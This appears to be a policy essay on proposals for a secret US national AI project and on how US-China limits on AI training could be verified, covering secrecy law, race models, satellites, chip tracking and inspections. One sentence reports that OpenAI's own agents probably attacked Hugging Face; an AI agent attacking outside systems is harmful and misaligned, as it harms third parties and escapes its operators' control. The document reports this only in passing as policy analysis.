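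Forethought tentatively opposes centralising AI development, mainly because a single project could concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, each limits what the others can do, customers can leave, and an employee who objects can work elsewhere. Whoever controlled a single project might control the world's most powerful technology with no competitor to stop them. Forethought's researchers have since argued that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, because a ruler with obedient machines would no longer need the soldiers and officials who have often refused to take part in coups.

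Secrecy would make the danger worse, because courts, journalists and most of Congress could not see what the project was for. Harris and Harris want safeguards so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. But they take the nuclear chain of command as a model, and Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US President alone may order a nuclear launch, which makes most Americans uncomfortable. She compares this to the present arrangement, in which the head of a single company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. A supporter of centralisation could fairly say that voters can at least remove a President, but they can do so only if they know what he has done, and a secret project would make that harder to find out.

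### What the law allows

If the government built AI in secret, people outside the project could still discover and publish the same methods. Complete secrecy would require barring them from publishing too, as the born-secret rule does for nuclear weapons.

The 1979 case against *The Progressive*, the only court test of that rule, shows how difficult this is. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote the article, wanted to show that an ordinary citizen could work out the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He had read public sources, visited weapons plants and talked to scientists. The judge who granted the injunction doubted that the article gave complete instructions for building a bomb, but thought it might help a country build one sooner, and reasoned that people must be alive to benefit from freedom of speech. Some of the evidence was secret, so the magazine's lawyers could not discuss it with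 their clients.

The injunction lasted about six months, until a small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from another amateur with much of the same information. *The Progressive* published its article that November. By going to court, the government had confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which no reader could otherwise have known. The Soviets had learned about reactor poisoning in much the same way, from a deletion in the Smyth Report.

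Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not proved that grave harm would surely follow. The government could point to actual explosions in the case of the hydrogen bomb, but it had no comparable demonstration for AI when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence of danger, but a judge would still ask whether publishing a particular paper would cause a disaster.

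Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not weights, which only a machine can use. Courts could also uphold a licensing system for releasing models if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government had to justify any refusal. The state therefore seems likely to be allowed to restrict weights, which are easiest to guard, but would find it harder to suppress ideas legally.

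The government has ways around the First Amendment. Anyone who joined the project would sign a nondisclosure agreement, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the President compel companies to accept contracts and take control of scarce supplies. If the project took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, so officials would not need to ban anything. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act gives the President these powers without action by Congress.

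American classification orders do not bind researchers abroad. A foreign reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium and a weapons plant to build a bomb, whereas several Chinese companies already have the chips and staff to use a new training method. If one of them discovered the method first and published it, an American classification order would restrict mainly Americans.

### Disputes over the comparison

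Writing in 2013 about new Manhattan Projects in general, Wellerstein pointed out that nobody publicly called for the first one, and that its security officers would have visited anyone who had. He also blamed the wartime secrecy for leaving the United States without a coherent atomic policy in 1945. A secret superintelligence project could likewise produce a finished system with no agreed plan for it. To prevent this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the leaders plan from the start for the period after AGI.

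Wellerstein allowed one exception, for a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb seemed in 1942. Defenders of a national project can say that a Chinese superintelligence would be such a threat. But for most of the war, the fear of a German bomb was mistaken, and secrecy helped to prolong that fear. To use the exception, defenders would need good evidence about China's progress and a way for people who disagree to examine it.

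Other critics object that AI's history differs from that of the atomic bomb. According to Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, the government began the atomic project, oversaw all of it and understood the science, while companies lead in AI. Tooze, in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts such comparisons because people choose episodes that ended tolerably and take comfort from them. In a newspaper column, he adds that today's leading figures are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, whereas those of the atomic project were scientists, soldiers and officials. A defender of a national AI project could accept all these points and treat them as reasons for the state to take over. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* stresses that the Army's main contribution in the 1940s was to build and guard the places where others did the science, and a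 government could do that again.

The more serious disagreement is about what kind of technology AI is. According to a piece in Lawfare, AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, and the Manhattan Project has misled people into expecting a "wonder weapon". Gibbons similarly notes that nothing in the nuclear field is like releasing a powerful, adaptable tool to the public. If they are right, most of the benefit comes from letting many people use and adapt the technology, and a secret project would forgo much of it. Harris and Harris respond by promising an "offramp" that would eventually bring the technology to ordinary Americans. Atomic energy came with a similar promise, but US law did not let companies own a reactor until 1954.

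The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* proposes a looser model. It is named after the 2020 programme in which the US government paid companies in advance for Covid vaccines that they developed and tested themselves. A similar programme for AI could pay for the strictest security around model weights while leaving the research to companies that can hire foreigners, publish some of their work and refuse a contract. This would not satisfy people who think the training methods must also stay secret.

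## Verifying AI agreements between states that keep secrets

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Large training runs are an obvious target because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a California law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A treaty could use one of these thresholds, but each government would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

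### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have announced no such limit. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that week, both governments announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, but Washington wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

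China and the United States also seem to count the meetings differently. China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held the first session during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the United States expected the first talks in November. It lists possible topics, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

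These are sensible topics to start with, because neither country gains from the other's accidents. But an alert depends on the sender's word, so the channel isn't a form of verification. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that in mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government may also not know it has something to report. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

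Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be allowed to take major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A written text would not solve this problem, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds may leave the same record as one who thinks about it for an hour.

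The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue would be on 27 November. Neither government seems to have published any results. In a Caixin article on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be closer to a rule that somebody could check.

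The United States and China are still competing. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days later Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). A president who believes that will not value a limit highly, even if inspectors could check it well.

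### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why rivals seldom agree not to build weapons, even though such an agreement would save both sides money and often leave the balance of power about the same. They blame the trade-off between transparency and security. In some rivalries, any monitoring close enough to prove compliance would also help the other side to attack. They found evidence for this in Iraq after the 1991 war, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

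In Iraq, American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the organisations that hid weapons. Those organisations also protected Saddam Hussein, so his government had a reason to obstruct the inspectors whether or not it still had anything to hide.

A calculation with purely illustrative numbers shows the trade-off between catching cheats and protecting secrets. Suppose inspectors work at an intensity t, between 0 and 1, and catch a cheat with probability t. A state gains 4 by cheating but loses 10 if it is caught, so its expected gain is 4 − 10t, which falls to zero at t = 0.4. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 5 to the host state and that inspections expose secrets worth 20t² to it. At t = 0.4 the host loses 20 × 0.16 = 3.2, which is less than 5, so a deal is possible. If the secrets are twice as sensitive, the host loses 40t², which is 6.4 at the same intensity and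 more than the agreement is worth. Weaker inspections would invite cheating and stronger ones would expose even more, so no deal is possible, although both states would prefer an agreement that neither broke to having none.

A better source of outside information can make the agreement workable again. If satellites catch 20% of cheating without exposing anything that matters, and inspections work independently of them, inspections need to catch only 25% for a combined detection rate of 40% (1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4). Even with the more sensitive secrets, the loss from exposure is then only 40 × 0.0625 = 2.5. CORONA and its successors did something like this for missile treaties. A harsher penalty would also help, but it has to be believable, and the most likely penalty for breaking an AI limit is that the other side breaks it too.

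AI looks like a difficult case. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are hardest when a military technology looks the same as its civilian version and is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to examine many sites closely, and each inspection exposes a lot of information. The chips that train a model to plan cyberattacks can also train one to write advertisements, often in the same building.

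Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't explain every failure to reach an agreement. A state that expects to win a race may not want any limits, in which case better inspections wouldn't change its mind.

### When knowing about a rival makes things worse

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e for losing to a safe rival, where e is enmity, and 0 if there is a disaster.

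The table works this out for two completely hostile teams (e = 1) and a maximum skill of 2.

| What each team knows | Safety the winner chooses | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Its own skill only | Half its skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 42% |

Teams that know neither their own skill nor their rival's play safe, because giving up one percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by only about half a point. Once a team knows its own skill, a weak one cuts safety to have any chance of winning, and a strong one cuts a little to protect its position. When both teams' skill levels are public, the weaker team will drop every precaution if it has to, so the leader can keep its safety level only as high as its lead in skill without risking defeat.

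The effect of learning about a rival therefore depends on what the leader learns. A leader that has a skill of 1.6 and knows only its own skill chooses a safety of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk. If it learns that the rival's skill is 1.5, its lead is 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If it learns that the rival's skill is 0.5, the risk falls to zero. In this example, openness lowers the risk whenever the rival has less than half the leader's skill, which happens half the time. It still raises the risk on average, because once a lead is long enough for complete safety, a longer one can't reduce the risk further.

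The average result is also sensitive to the assumptions. With a maximum skill of 1, the risk is 67% whether or not the teams know about each other, and 50% if they know nothing at all. The model treats safety as a single number that trades off directly against speed, and it doesn't let the teams make agreements. I think it helps explain why openness can be dangerous, but I would give its percentages very little weight.

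*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, relaxes an earlier model's assumption that the better performer always wins. In the new model, the better performer is only more likely to win, and the paper varies how decisive a small lead is. Races in which a small lead is more decisive are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can lower the risk if rivals discover that they are far apart and relax, or raise it if they discover that they are close and take more risks.

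Openness seems most likely to help when the rivals are further apart than they fear, as in the missile gap, and when a small lead would not be decisive. The effect also depends on what they disclose. An inspector's report that China has run no training above the limit reveals little about how good Chinese researchers are, whereas Washington could judge how close the race was from a benchmark score for China's best unreleased model. A treaty can require the first kind of information without the second. It also restrains what each side does with the knowledge, which neither theoretical model accounts for.

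### Satellites and power

Of the ways to verify an AI agreement, satellite imagery exposes the fewest secrets, because states already photograph each other's territory. A large AI data centre is hard to disguise because it needs a substation and, since nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, rows of cooling equipment. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates for some of the largest AI data centres, most of them American. Its analysts count the cooling units in satellite images, work out how much heat they can remove, and compare this with building permits and company statements. Outsiders can do this without permission, though they would find fewer public documents for Chinese sites.

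Satellite images show how big a data centre is but not what it is computing, and an ordinary cloud service can use as much power as a forbidden training run. Electricity meters might help inspectors tell them apart. During training, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the power they draw rises and falls together. These swings can also damage the power grid, and companies want to get rid of them. Esha Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described several ways to do so in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). A state that wanted to cheat could use the same methods to hide a training run.

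### Counting chips

A state that knows where all the advanced chips are knows where a large training run could take place. Chips are suitable for counting because so few companies can make them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all the leading American designs. In principle, a treaty could register each chip at the factory and have inspectors check a random sample later, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium.

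However, the records are already incomplete. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The gap between the low and high estimates is larger than the number of chips in many data centres. If 140,000 chips as good as Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, were gathered in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

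China also makes its own chips, which American sales records don't cover. Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reports, but he also said they were ordering few of the American chips they were allowed to buy. Export controls may slow Chinese AI but also encourage China to build a supply of chips that Washington can't count. Inspectors could visit Chinese chip factories instead, but they would learn how many usable chips each one produced, which is one of the things Beijing would most like to hide.

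Software can help locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This method is cheap and reveals very little, but the chip's owner has to trust the software. In July 2025, while members of Congress were proposing compulsory location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had "backdoor" security risks. Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors. The dispute resembles the one over DES, except that the suspicion is between rival states.

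### Inspectors and information barriers

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, trace the cables and compare the operator's logs with the electricity bills. They might also learn who the customers are, how the operator connects its chips and where the cooling system is vulnerable to sabotage. With full access to the computers, they could check almost anything, but they could also steal the model weights.

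Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty with warheads, because detailed radiation measurements would reveal the design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed values and shows only a green or a red light. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such devices to test, for example, whether a container held more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium.

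Both sides have to trust the same box, which is difficult because the host worries that it might secretly record the measurements, and the inspector worries that it might show green whatever it measures. Each side suspects a box supplied by the other. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let each side choose some at random to take away and examine. The three parties made working prototypes but never used them to verify real warheads under a treaty.

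Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed another method in 2014 that avoids recording the secret. For example, if a genuine warhead would produce readings of 30, 50 and 20 on three detectors, the host secretly loads them with 70, 50 and 80 before the test. If the object is genuine, every detector ends at 100, and the inspector learns only that it matched. A fake leaves an uneven pattern. To stop the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead already known to be real. A team tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes.

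### Checking a training run without seeing the weights

Yonadav Shavit suggested a similar check for AI in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). At irregular intervals, each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights. It changes if the weights change, but the weights can't be recovered from it. The developer would later show inspectors a record of the training run. The inspectors would pick a few short stretches at random, repeat the calculation on a computer that both sides trusted, and check whether the fingerprints matched. The weights would never have to leave the developer's site. A developer that trained a bigger model than it had declared would have to explain what its chips were doing at the times when the fingerprints didn't match the record.

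This scheme depends on the chips reporting accurately while the suspected state has them. Some chips can already produce a signed statement of what they are running. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected processors. An attacker with those keys could also forge the statements used to verify Nvidia's AI chips. Unlike an ordinary hacker, a government cheating in its own data centre would have the physical access the attack needs.

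Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory remove the need to trust the chip. Such a proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing anything else about it. But the proofs take far too long to produce. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported a large improvement, but their method still needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a network with ten million parameters. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and are trained over a huge number of steps.

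In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues review ways to verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. They think states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one failed, others might still detect cheating. But they warn that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them. A treaty signed now would have to rely mainly on satellites, partial chip records and visits, and the visits would expose the most secret information.

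### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees know what a building is for, and they can tell inspectors without handing over model weights. Inspectors could ask a random sample of engineers what they had worked on, then compare the answers. Honest answers should agree, while engineers telling a cover story would all have to memorise the same details. This works only if employees can talk freely. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists would speak to UN inspectors only with an official present or a tape recorder running, and the inspectors could not tell whether the scientists were hiding weapons or were afraid.

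Whistleblowers can also come forward between visits. If each of 500 insiders independently had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 39%. The true chance could be far lower, since Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people and kept its main secrets for well over a decade. Secrecy laws are the main obstacle. California's 2025 law protects some employees who warn American officials about catastrophic risks, but an American engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a classified project would probably go to prison. A Chinese engineer who spoke to Americans could face a harsher punishment. A treaty would have to make reporting to the inspectors legal in both countries. I think either government would find this one of the hardest measures to accept, even though it is among the least technically demanding.

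### How small a hidden project could be

The table gives a rough idea of what a cheating state would have to hide. It assumes H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, with each chip using 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A state that took a year instead would need about a quarter of the chips and power.

| Size of the run, in operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
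| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A hidden site for the largest training run would need as much electricity as a city, and analysts would have a good chance of noticing its construction. A 45-megawatt site could look like a factory or be hidden inside one, although buying 32,000 chips would still be hard to conceal. A run of 10²⁵ operations would fit in a warehouse, and satellites alone would probably miss it.

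Small training runs can produce important models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in about two months, using roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have allowed this run, yet V3 came close to the best American models of its time on many tests. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this requirement had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a fixed limit would steadily become less effective.

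A state could also cheat by splitting a training run among several sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it doesn't prove that anyone could train a frontier model this way. But states linking a few dozen buildings with their own fibre would find this easier than a company using the ordinary internet.

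One answer is to set a much lower limit. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty that would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Under the table's assumptions, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Any larger hidden cluster would be a violation, whatever it was computing. This would simplify inspection, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan's ban on national uranium mines would have. But a 16-chip threshold would also cover universities, hospitals and ordinary companies, so inspectors would have to enter far more buildings, and far more owners would have secrets to protect.

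Even if the other side could detect every hidden site, a state could still break the agreement at its declared ones. A state with 320,000 registered chips could expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in three months. The other side would know at once, but it would have only those three months to decide what to do.
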